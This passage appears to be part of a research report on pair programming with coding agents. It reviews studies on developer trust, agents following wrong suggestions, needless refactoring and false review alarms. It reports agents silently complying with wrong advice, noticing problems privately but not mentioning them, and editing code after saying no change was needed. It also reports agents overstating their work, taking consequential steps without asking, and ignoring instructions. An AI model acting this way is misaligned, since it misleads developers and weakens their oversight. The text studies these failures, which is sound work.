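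The students mostly asked the AI about syntax and basic concepts, and turned to each other to exchange ideas. One student found it harder to cooperate with a teammate while using AI, because talking to the AI was a separate conversation that required an immediate reaction. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites Ganeshan and Kobbenes, who similarly found that developers used AI to speed up their work when alone but sometimes saw it as an interruption when pairing.

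### Less explaining and less checking

Kuttal and colleagues also counted the remarks that passed on useful knowledge about the editing tool, the programming language, a bug, the code, the game or a technique such as writing tests first. The nine human pairs made 760 such remarks, or 84 per session. The 14 sessions with the agent contained 558, or 40 per session, and only 104 of those came from the agent. The human participants made the other 454, explaining things to a partner that couldn't learn from them.

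PairBuddy's script caused some of this difference. The agent supplied outlines of code and often fixed errors without saying why. When people asked it to explain its code, it apologised for not being good at understanding logic, and one participant then stopped asking such questions. One human pair, by contrast, spent three minutes discussing why the game board wouldn't print.

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* compared developers who solved a programming task in pairs with developers who solved it alone with GitHub Copilot. The researchers looked for episodes of knowledge transfer, meaning stretches of a session in which a developer could learn something about a particular topic. An episode could begin with a question or with an explanation the partner volunteered. Successful episodes were about as frequent with Copilot as with a human partner. But developers accepted the AI's suggestions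 with less scrutiny, as *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* also notes. They may therefore have picked up more of its mistakes along with the useful knowledge.

People who worked with PairBuddy took most of its advice. They filled in the code it gave them but didn't refine it, whereas human partners modified each other's code when necessary. After adding code, the agent sometimes said it wasn't sure the code would work, but people didn't respond to the warning. They also ignored its doubts about their own code, which were the closest thing to pushback in the study.

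People ignored the agent 22 times, while in the human pairs one partner ignored the other only once. One participant said he hadn't considered the agent's feelings. The agent may have given people more to ignore, since it asked permission before every edit, and Kuttal and colleagues didn't adjust for how often it spoke. Still, most people would answer a colleague who had just raised a doubt, because ignoring them would be rude.

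People ignore an AI partner more than a human one, and they also check its suggestions less. In both cases they avoid a discussion that a human partner would expect. An objection to the payment retries would need that discussion.

### What a second person adds

*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* tested what a human partner adds to programming with an AI. Daryanto and colleagues recruited ten pairs of computer science students who already knew their partners. Each student spent 17 minutes in each of three arrangements: alone with an AI, with a partner and one shared AI, and with a partner while each had a personal AI. The AI used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and gave hints before full solutions. It could also speak up when nobody had typed or talked for five seconds.

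| | Alone with AI | Pair with shared AI | Pair with personal AIs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the code written by AI | 23.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| AI suggestions used or discussed | 83% | 67% | 45% |
| Felt responsible for understanding suggestions first (1 to 7) | 2.80 | 6.05 | 2.60 |
| Found the AI disruptive (1 to 7) | 6.01 | 2.71 | 6.18 |
| Average number of subtasks finished | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

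The students used far less AI-written code when they had a human partner. The 23.1% figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 4% to 67%, but the drop was statistically significant. Several students said a partner made them more careful. One didn't want to be "looked down upon" for relying on AI.

This feeling of responsibility can't explain the whole drop. Students felt much more responsible only when they shared the AI, yet they used just as little of its code when each had their own. Perhaps they were busy talking to each other and had less reason to ask the AI for code. Having a partner didn't always help, though. One pair hardly talked and took 56% of its code from the AI, which one of the two attributed to habit.

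The students also disagreed roughly five times as often when they had a human partner. The published percentages work out to about 8 disagreements in the 20 solo sessions, compared with 41 in the ten paired sessions with a shared AI and 37 in the ten with personal AIs. Pairs gave a reason for a proposal 77 times with a shared AI and 35 times with personal ones, while students working alone never did. The counts don't separate disagreement with the partner from disagreement with the AI, so students in pairs may have been no more willing to contradict the AI than those working alone.

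None of this led to more finished work. Pairs took the same 17 minutes as students working alone, and so used twice the working time in total. They completed slightly fewer subtasks, though the difference was not significant. The benefit might come later if the students understood their code better, but they only reported how much they felt they had learned and weren't tested on it. The study also had no human pairs working without AI, so its results can't show whether the AI helped the pairs or got in their way.

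None of these comparisons varied how much the AI disagreed while keeping everything else the same. The amount of disagreement could matter. Ma, Wu and Koedinger cite research by Murphy and colleagues in which human pairs who critiqued each other's ideas more debugged more successfully. But partners who understand a program well may find more to criticise and also fix more bugs, so this doesn't show that a more critical AI would help.

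### Which differences are likely to last?

Some of the differences came from tools that are already out of date. PairBuddy couldn't explain its code, but a current agent can explain every line. Some students in Lyu and colleagues' study lost time switching between their code and a chatbot in a separate window. An agent that works directly on the project's files largely avoids this problem. The AI in the study of pairs sometimes kept talking when students wanted to resume their conversation, which better turn-taking could fix.

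The lack of embarrassment is more likely to last. One of PairBuddy's partners said she found it embarrassing to make mistakes around colleagues but didn't think the agent judged her. Not feeling judged makes it easier to admit being stuck, but it also removes the pressure felt by the student who worried about seeming to rely on AI. Without that pressure, people may copy code they don't understand.

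An agent has no stake in the project either. A colleague who may have to maintain the code next year has a reason to argue about it now. Professional developers seem aware of the difference. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), experienced developers enjoyed working with agents but preferred to lead when brainstorming, using the agent only for inspiration. One developer doubted that people were ready to hand responsibility for software engineering to an AI.

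Some of those developers used agents to clarify their own thinking. One called the agent a "rubber ducky", after programmers' habit of explaining a problem to a toy duck until they notice the mistake themselves. If pairing is useful partly because programmers explain their thinking aloud, an agent can provide that benefit even when its replies add nothing. But the developer still has to do the explaining, and the students who worked alone with an AI spoke only about half as much as each student in a pair.

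An agent doesn't get tired, which is an advantage until the developer gets tired. The blog post *Pair Programming in the Age of Agents* points out that a human partner notices when it's time for a break, whereas the author's agent ends almost every response with a question, which makes it harder to stop. This is at least partly a design choice, since a tool could suggest a break after two hours.

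An AI partner and a human colleague can draw on different information about past decisions. According to *Pair Programming in the Age of Agents*, developers know where they have made compromises in their code and where these cause trouble, but an agent has this information only if somebody has written it down. The paper recommends keeping records of design decisions that both colleagues and agents can read. An agent can read a long file of these records at the start of every session, while a colleague may have forgotten most of it. But the colleague may remember last week's argument about payments even if nobody took notes. Without a record of that argument, an agent could raise the same objection every session, and the developer would soon stop reading it.

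It is harder to say whether developers will keep checking an AI's suggestions less than a colleague's. They may check less because nobody is watching or because the suggestions are usually right. If it is because the suggestions are usually right, better models would make them check even less. In Daryanto and colleagues' sessions, which lasted only 90 minutes, the students used more AI-written code in the later tasks and felt less responsible for understanding it. They may have been getting used to the AI or just tired.

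## Do coding agents object when the developer is wrong?

Coding agents often go along with a developer's mistaken idea, even on tasks they can do well when the developer doesn't suggest it. They also object to requests that are fine. Most studies count only one of these mistakes, which isn't enough to tell how good an agent's judgement is, because an agent can avoid either one by always objecting or always accepting.

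### A wrong suggestion in a solvable task

Programmers speak of an XY problem when somebody asks for help with a solution, X, that won't fix their actual problem, Y. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, give the example of a driver who asks how to install a louder stereo when the engine is making a terrifying rattle. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, turn existing tests of AI agents into XY problems in four steps:

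1. They take a task with a known solution and an automatic way to check the result.
2. An AI model that can see the solution writes a plausible but wrong suggestion, usually beginning with "I think".
3. The agent gets the task together with the suggestion, and they check its result in the same way as before.
4. They compare its score with its score on the original tasks.

The suggestion is only a hint, so the agent can still succeed by ignoring it. The measure of damage is

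relative change = (score with suggestions − original score) ÷ original score

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, originally solved 90.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source projects. With the wrong suggestions, it solved 75.5%, a relative drop of 16%.

The table shows results for three sets of programming and command-line tasks. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks that often involve several files, and Terminal-Bench has tasks such as configuring a server.

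| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 → 68.8 (−11%) | 53.8 → 37.2 (−31%) | 67.4 → 36.0 (−47%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 → 70.8 (−9%) | 53.8 → 42.8 (−20%) | 68.5 → 44.9 (−34%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 → 71.4 (−11%) | 61.5 → 63.0 (+2%) | 67.4 → 53.9 (−20%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 → 75.5 (−16%) | 71.0 → 59.5 (−16%) | 67.9 → 61.7 (−9%) |
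| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 (−20%) | 57.5 → 48.0 (−17%) | 76.5 → 58.0 (−24%) |

Fourteen of the fifteen scores fell. The largest fall was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from solving 60 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to 32.

In the one case where the score rose, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved three more of its 200 SWE-bench Pro tasks with the wrong suggestions than without them. It solved eleven tasks that it had failed without the suggestions and failed eight that it had solved. Agents' results vary enough from run to run that this gain could easily be chance.

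Stronger models were not clearly more resistant. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models with the best original scores saw their scores fall the most. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on Terminal-Bench, but the comparison is uneven because each Gemini model received suggestions it wrote itself, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the suggestions for Claude and GPT.

The test is also harsher than ordinary work because every suggestion in it is wrong. Developers' suggestions about their own code are often right, so an agent that ignored them all would score very well on XYEval but be frustrating to work with.

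### The agents rarely examined the advice

Wu, Li and colleagues had an AI model read the records of the agents' reasoning and actions and classify the cases in which an agent followed a user's wrong suggestion. Most often, the agent accepted the suggestion as fact, which happened in 54% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89% with GPT 5.5. Agents seldom expressed a doubt and then complied, although Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 19% of its cases. They appealed to the user's authority in at most 10% of cases, though one agent's reasoning included the line "I MUST obey the user." Some agents later treated the user's idea as their own hypothesis.

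Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches a decision. But if these records are roughly right, in most cases of silent compliance the agent had no doubts when it should have. Encouraging agents to voice their doubts won't help much in those cases.

A general warning about XY problems helped more on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench, it reduced the drop in Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 47% to 18% and eliminated the drop in Gemini 3.7 Flash's. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop stayed at 11% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's only went from 9% to 7%. When the researchers told these two models exactly which suggestion was wrong, their scores on SWE-bench Verified returned almost to the original level or slightly above it. So the agents could still do the tasks, but they didn't work out for themselves which advice to distrust.

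When the researchers ordered Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash to follow the wrong suggestions, the two models still solved 50% and 61% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, because failing tests led them to change course. Tests help only if at least one can expose the mistake. The shop's tests would pass with the payment retries in place unless one of them covered a slow response.

These scores also don't show whether an agent told the user it disagreed. An agent could silently drop the wrong idea, fix the bug and still get full marks.

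Wu, Li and colleagues studied communication in simulated customer-service dialogues for an airline, a shop and a phone company, which involved no coding. On average, three Gemini models recognised the problem in their private reasoning in 92% of the dialogues. Gemini 3.1 Pro left the problem unmentioned in 23% of the dialogues where it had recognised it, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 31% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 34%. In one dialogue, an agent correctly refused a refund but handed the case to a human after the customer asked, "Are you calling me a liar?"

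A customer-service agent can check a request against a written policy, so it probably notices problems more easily than a coding agent would. The dialogues still show that noticing a problem and mentioning it are separate steps.

### Ten requests to improve clean code

The refactoring experiment by Jiang and colleagues tested unnecessary requests rather than mistaken ones. It used 60 Java programs: 50 short solutions to standard algorithm problems and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated developer asked each of five models to refactor each program ten times, but was not allowed to say what to change or why.

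The first edit was often useful. Measures such as code complexity improved sharply after it and then hardly at all. Later edits added code and made the parts of a program depend more on each other. An agent that edited each program once and then stopped would have left the code unchanged in 2,700 of the 3,000 turns, instead of the 454 mentioned earlier.

Before first stopping on the short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed about 8 times as many lines as the original program contained, and GPT-5.4 changed about 31 times as many. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped soonest, after about three requests on average, but it started again when the developer kept asking and then changed nearly seven times as many lines as the original program contained.

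On the student projects, Claude Opus 4.8 also edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said that no change was needed. This figure is uncertain because Jiang and colleagues found such statements with a keyword search. Across the whole experiment, the search flagged about 600 turns, and the agent had edited the code in roughly 170 of them. Jiang and colleagues count these 170 turns as errors when they assess the search, but as contradictions by the agent when they calculate percentages like this one. In some of these turns, the agent may have said that one part of a program was finished while it worked on another.

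It is also possible that the developer wants the edits. Someone who asks for more refactoring ten times seems to want it. Tastes in code differ, an edit is easy to undo, and a repeated request may mean that the developer disliked the last result. An agent that refused would be putting its own taste above the developer's.

This is a good reason to make a second edit, but not to make a tenth without comment. By then, the agent has rewritten the program several times without being given a reason, and somebody has to review and maintain the result. The agent can speak up without refusing, either by making the edit and mentioning that the code is no longer improving, or by asking what the developer is trying to achieve. The simulated developer couldn't have answered that question, so the experiment ruled out the most natural way to end such a conversation.

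Jiang and colleagues checked whether the result depended on this strange developer. When an expert-style developer gave concrete directions instead, the agents changed even more code before stopping. That isn't clearly over-compliance, because the agents were carrying out concrete directions. The agents also kept editing large open-source projects such as Elasticsearch, but these nearly always have something left to improve. The evidence of needless editing is therefore strongest for small, clean programs.

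### Objections to code that was fine

The best evidence about false alarms comes from code review, where developers often reply publicly to an agent's comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex left on proposed changes to 341 open-source Python projects.

People marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. The unresolved comments aren't necessarily false alarms. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of them to find out what had happened.

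| Developer's response | Discussions |
| --- | --- |
| Accepted the comment but never marked it as resolved | 114 |
| The code was like that on purpose | 112 |
| The comment was wrong | 67 |
| Disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 |
| The code already dealt with the problem | 12 |
| Other responses, such as postponing the work | 126 |

In 191 of the discussions (41%), the developer replied that the code was deliberate, that the comment was wrong, or that the code already handled the problem. One agent commented that an alert was slow to disappear, and the developer explained that it was only supposed to disappear the next time the page loaded. Another agent asked for a check that was already there four lines above.

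A project's most active contributors were more likely to say that the code was deliberate. They gave this answer in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for other contributors. They probably knew more about why the code looked as it did, and such reasons are often missing from the files an agent can read. (The paper's summary says that these contributors rejected over 72% of comments for this reason. In fact, they account for 72% of the 112 discussions in which anybody gave it.)

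The 41% doesn't measure how often the agents raised false alarms, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments got any reply, and people may be more likely to reply to comments that annoy them. Developers can also be wrong about their own code, like the programmer in the earlier recording who rejected a stricter test. These agents were commenting on finished changes, and an agent that objects to a request has even less information to work from.

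Developers resolved 75.5% of the comments that came with a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those without one. The gap may partly be because simple problems are easier to write a patch for, but a patch also shows the developer exactly what change the agent is proposing. The length and clarity of a comment made little difference to whether developers resolved it.

### Misses and false alarms together

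Even an agent with fairly good judgement can be wrong in most of its objections. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer makes 100 requests and 10 are flawed.

| | Agent objects | Agent complies | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed requests | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound requests | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The agent objects to 60% of the flawed requests and 10% of the sound ones. But there are nine times as many sound requests, so out of 100 requests it objects to 6 flawed ones and 9 sound ones, and only 40% of its objections are right.

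The same agent would seem much worse to a developer who makes only 2 flawed requests in 100. It would catch 1.2 of them on average and object to 9.8 of the 98 sound ones, so only 11% of its objections would be right. At that rate, a warning like the earlier one about payments would take 5 minutes to hear and save only about 3 minutes on average.

If we made the agent quicker to object, it might catch 8 of the first developer's 10 flawed requests but also object to 27 sound ones, so only 23% of its objections would be right. If it instead caught 8 because it had become better at telling flawed requests from sound ones, and still objected to 9 sound ones, 47% would be right.

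Some evidence suggests that the main problem is agents' judgement. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that missed a mistake built their later work on it, and agents asked to review code could "barely tell right from wrong". Telling such an agent to object more often would mostly replace missed mistakes with false alarms.

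Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, found this trade-off when users challenged models' answers to difficult exam questions. Half of the challenges were mistaken and half pointed out a real error. As Bui's prompts told the models more forcefully to stand firm, the models resisted more of the mistaken challenges but also rejected more of the valid ones.

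### Results on newer models

All the models in XYEval and the refactoring experiment have successors, some of which do better on *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a test that includes both kinds of mistake. Senior engineers wrote its 60 tasks, each built around something that a leading model had got wrong. Ten of the tasks contain a false premise that the agent should refute.

In some tasks, the agent should notice a danger that the user hasn't mentioned. In one, the user asks it to fix a typo in a configuration file, but deploying the corrected file could replace the load balancer, which spreads visitors across servers. The agent should point this out before anyone deploys the file.

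Other tasks test whether the agent can avoid needless work or needless suspicion. In one, a user of a charity app asked to be able to split donations between several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built this feature, with 267 passing tests, although the app already had it and the agent had come across the relevant code. The agent should have pointed to the existing feature and asked what the user needed. Heiner and colleagues include both types of task because an agent that suspects everything would do well on a test made only of dangers.

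In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52% of its attempts, compared with 32% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 34% and GPT-6 Astra 31%, while 13 other models passed 19% or less. An attempt also fails if the code doesn't work or if the model overstates its work in the final report. Only 51 of the 374 criteria that can fail an attempt cover things like questioning assumptions and pointing out risks. The large improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 could therefore have come from any of these skills.

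Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked whether a request's premise was true before acting on it more often than Opus 5.5 did, and its overall score was 4.5 points higher. This is weak evidence that checking helped, since a difference that small could be chance.

In Bui's experiments, Gemini 4.0 Argon still made an unnecessary edit 58% of the time after a simulated user wrongly complained about its code without naming a failing case.

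### Training models to please people

Agents' agreeableness probably comes partly from how companies train the underlying models. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the main model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, this training can make the main model more agreeable.

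Coding agents do seem to tend to agree with the developer rather than object. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

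It is less clear how a mild preference turns into a strong habit. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) point out that most of the evidence is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training procedure. They propose a change to training that stops agreement from increasing while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce.

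Users may also reward sycophancy after a model's release. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, yet they trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judges its models by user satisfaction could therefore make them worse without noticing.

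Schwardmann (2026) is more optimistic in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, the AI was measurably sycophantic, but its advice was also informative enough to move people away from their initial leanings on average. The participants didn't prefer more sycophancy, and leading models weren't becoming more sycophantic over time. A Stanford study found the opposite trend, according to Gubailovsky's Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

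None of these studies was about programming. A developer who accepts flattering advice about code may see the code fail a test an hour later, while somebody who accepts flattering advice about a quarrel may never find out that it was bad. Developers could therefore learn to value an agent that objects, at least when the mistakes show up quickly. But some mistakes, such as a double payment, might not show up until a customer complains.

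### When an instruction outranks the code

Agents can also follow a mistaken instruction because of the form it comes in. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested what agents do when their file of standing instructions is out of date. Teams often forget to update these files, so a file may still tell the agent to report progress with Python's print command long after the team has switched all its code to a logging system.

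Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which an outdated instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project twice. The agents followed the file in 90% of their choices and the existing code in 4%.

Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the instruction file and the code in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. In one reply, it listed the modules that "go against CLAUDE.md" (the instruction file), as if the code were at fault. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

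Xu and Wu blame the way models rank what they read. The agent software presents the instruction file as instructions and the code as the output of a file-reading tool. Companies train models to give tool output less authority so that commands in a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. This precaution is sensible, but it also gives an outdated line in the instruction file more authority than the code it is supposed to describe.

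The remedy was to add one sentence to the user's instruction file, an instruction to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report every inconsistency. The agents then followed the code in 91% of their choices and reported the conflicts in all 160 runs. The tests passed in every run, compared with 89% of runs without the instruction.

The file was always the outdated source in this experiment. If a team has just chosen a new convention but hasn't updated its code yet, the same sentence would make the agent follow the old convention. The second half of the sentence matters more in that case, because the developer at least learns about the conflict.

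### Checking before agreeing

In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Microsoft researcher Sarkar (2024) argues for a much broader change. Sarkar thinks people usually imagine AI as either an obedient servant or a dangerous rebel, and proposes a provocateur as a practical alternative. The essay opens with the example of a history professor whose course questions the "great white men" view of American history. The professor asks an AI how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy and gets a summary of the general consensus.

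A mistaken challenge can still be useful in a history seminar, because the students have to think of an answer, but it is much less useful to a developer who wants a working checkout page. A coding agent that followed Sarkar's advice would therefore need to pick out the requests that deserve a challenge.

A developer's tone can make some difference to whether an agent objects. Jagannathan and Mirchandani (2026), in *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior*, report that sarcastic prompts increased coding models' sycophancy by 82.5% compared with neutral ones, and polite prompts by 36.4%. They recommend a neutral, professional tone. It would be strange if saying please made an agent less likely to object, and that result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

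Bui's own remedy is more promising because it protected correct work without making the models much more stubborn. Before the agent reads the user's next message, it writes down its main claims about the work, what it has checked and how confident it is. If the user then complains vaguely about something the agent has tested, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. It investigates specific complaints.

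One of Bui's experiments used reports and calculations instead of code. Users wrongly criticised 75 good drafts and correctly criticised 25 flawed ones.

| When the agent wrote its record | Good drafts it spoiled (of 75) | Flawed drafts it fixed (of 25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 41 | 24 |
| After reading the criticism | 34 | 24 |
| Before reading the criticism | 9 | 23 |

The timing made most of the difference. Once an agent had read the criticism, it tended to write a record that agreed with it.

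The method also helped with code, cutting Gemini 4.0 Argon's rate of unnecessary edits after mistaken complaints from 58% to 23%. But the simulated users mostly made short complaints without evidence, which are easier to resist than detailed, plausible ones. The agent sometimes copied an earlier mistaken complaint into its record as if the complaint had been verified. Smaller models could also stick with unfinished code if they wrote the record too early.

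The same idea might work on the wrong suggestions in XYEval. The agent could read the bug report and write down its own diagnosis before it sees the developer's theory, then compare the two. If they differ, the agent can raise a specific disagreement and run a test to settle it. Bui didn't try this, and developers would have to make an effort to separate the problem from their theory about it, since they tend to put both in the same sentence.

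## Who decides when the partners disagree?

When two programmers of similar skill disagree, they usually talk until they agree, but the one at the keyboard tends to decide small matters. A coding agent usually writes the code, while the developer has the right to overrule it. That right is of little use if the developer learns of the disagreement only when the work is hard to undo.

### The advantage of the keyboard

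Chong and Hurlbutt found that partners with similar expertise constantly asked for each other's views and generally tried to reach a consensus before acting. But whoever controlled the keyboard and mouse made the final decision about which of the other partner's suggestions to follow. On minor matters, the typist often did what they preferred.

Evan and Dale, two programmers on Team A, had this kind of dispute while looking for a bug in a function they had just written. They were using a debugger, which pauses a running program at marked lines, called breakpoints, so programmers can see what it is doing. Dale, who was typing, ran the program to one breakpoint, then the next, and began stepping through the code line by line. Evan told him to press F9 instead, which would run the program straight to the next breakpoint. Dale answered mildly that he wanted to go where he was going. Evan got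 as far as "But", and Dale carried on. A moment later, Dale pressed F9 when he chose to.

Evan never explained why F9 was better, so it isn't clear whose way was faster. Dale could keep pressing keys without winning the argument. Chong and Hurlbutt call this exchange unusually direct and say politeness and mutual respect mostly limited such behaviour to unimportant decisions. But the partners were peers, so even when they agreed, the typist followed the agreement voluntarily.

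Once the typist had acted, the other partner usually found it easier to agree than to get the action undone, so a small decision could stand without anyone having been persuaded. The partners on Team A swapped control so often that the typist's advantage partly evened out. On Team B, differences in expertise mostly hid this advantage.

This finding rests mainly on one study of two teams. Chong and Hurlbutt didn't report how often typists got their way, and they noted in 2007 that few researchers had studied how partners interact. Padberg and Müller, whose experiment they cite, found that pairs who felt more comfortable together performed better, but didn't investigate why those pairs were comfortable. These pairs may have found it easier to disagree or had less to disagree about. The quarrels that Ververs and colleagues analysed are also individual cases, chosen because something had gone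 wrong.

### A typist who takes orders

Dale and Evan had equal standing, so controlling the keyboard was enough to give Dale the final say. When a user works with an AI agent, the agent has practical control because it writes the code, but the user has formal authority.

| | Two programmers of equal standing | Developer and coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who types | Either, often in turns | Usually the agent |
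| Who may give orders | Neither | The developer |
| How to stop the typist | Speak up or reach for the keyboard | Press a key, or refuse permission in advance |
| What the other partner sees | Nearly every keystroke | Often only the result |
| What it takes to undo a change | Some typing and perhaps an awkward conversation | One command, if nothing outside the project has changed |

Undoing an agent's work is easier in one way, because the developer doesn't have to be polite about it. A version control system, which keeps a project's history, can restore yesterday's code in seconds. But the developer first has to know there is something to undo. While Evan could see Dale ignoring him, a developer may not notice that an agent has replaced the payment retries with a longer wait.

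An agent's finished change may therefore stay in place by default, as Dale's did, but mainly because the developer would have to find and understand it before objecting. Undoing the change also gets harder over time. If the agent has since written five other files that depend on the longer wait, restoring the old code breaks them.

Developers discard a lot of what agents write. Baumann and colleagues replayed the agents' edits and compared them with the code that developers committed. They found that 59.4% of the agents' code survived. Developers deleted about 30% before committing, and the agents rewrote most of the rest. The true survival rate may be lower, because the data leave out sessions whose results the developer abandoned entirely.

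A larger share of the agents' code survived in sessions where they wrote nearly all the code (65.0%) than in sessions where the developer also wrote some (55.9%). Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean the code was better or that the developers checked it less. If they checked it less, the agents' code was being kept by default because it was already written.

### How often developers and agents step in

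The same collection of sessions shows how often developers and agents stop each other. The September 2026 version contains more than 229,000 requests by 589 developers across about 700 projects. The following rates cover only Claude Code, which accounts for about 69% of the sessions. A turn is one request and the agent's response to it.

| What happened | Share of turns |
| --- | --- |
| The developer corrected or rejected the result, or reported that it didn't work | 45.7% |
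| The developer interrupted the agent | 4.5% |
| The agent stopped to ask for clarification | About 3% |

Developers stepped in on about half of all turns, roughly sixteen times as often as the agent stopped to ask. The rate was about the same when the agent wrote all the code.

Many of these cases aren't disagreements about what to do. In one session, the agent reported a successful fix and the developer replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. In another, the developer asked for an update to a project's introductory file, but the agent began running installation commands, so the developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The count also includes developers who changed their own minds, for example by deciding to skip the tests after all.

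A small AI model sorted the developers' messages. It correctly identified whether the developer was pushing back in 79 of 100 messages that people had also labelled. The overall rate could therefore be several percentage points too high or too low, but it would still be far above 3%.

The 3% figure appears to count only the times an agent used a special tool for asking questions, so it leaves out any agent that finished the job and mentioned a doubt in its closing message. Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents rarely signal uncertainty, but the rate of questions can't establish that by itself.

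The timing of the interruptions is more encouraging. In 14.7% of the interrupted turns, the agent had just finished its plan and prepared to start work, although this step made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions overall. At that point the developer can reject an idea before any code depends on it. The median turn also lasted only about 20 seconds, so a developer who objected afterwards often had little to undo. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 55 minutes, and a developer who objected after one of those could have much more to undo.

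Developers pushed back most often, on 74% of turns, when working on the visible parts of a program, such as buttons and page layouts, or repairing version control records. The repairs came mostly from a single project. People have strong tastes about how a page looks, and they can see at a glance when they dislike it. A badly designed payment request doesn't show on the screen, so fewer complaints about such code wouldn't mean that developers agreed with it.

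### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent can leave the developer out of a decision, or hand over decisions that the developer expected it to make. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected complaints of both kinds in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect, and sorted the 6,623 failures they found into 23 categories.

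In 4.2% of the failures, the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. One Copilot user complained that a human co-developer would have paused. In 1.2%, the agent asked when it should have gone ahead. Far more often, the user had already decided and the agent did something else. It ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the failures and departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, in another 11.5%.

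These percentages describe what people complain about on Reddit, which is a poor guide to what happens to them. Only 1.4% of the failures involved an agent that deferred to the user against the evidence, probably because people rarely complain about an agent that agreed with them. When Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, 15 of the 17 who rated this failure said it had happened to them.

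The 73 users also rated how serious each failure was on a five-point scale. Needless questions averaged 1.93, among the lowest ratings. Users considered consequential steps taken without approval more serious and harder to notice than the average failure. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, but the difference is plausible because a needless question wastes a minute and is obvious, while an unapproved change to the payment system can go unnoticed for weeks.

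An agent has good reason to ask before serious steps, but not before every step, because people stop reading requests that arrive too often. One participant forbade the agent to write code until they had agreed on the scope, and required it to get approval before expanding the task. This way, they can disagree at the start, before either has finished work to defend.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

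Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent among its five core values. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

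The Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI sets the outer limits, "developers" direct applications within them, and "users" direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A "developer" here is someone who builds a product on the model, so a programmer who gives orders to a coding agent is normally a "user". In the version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, the model should obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safer answer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the chain fundamentally unchanged.

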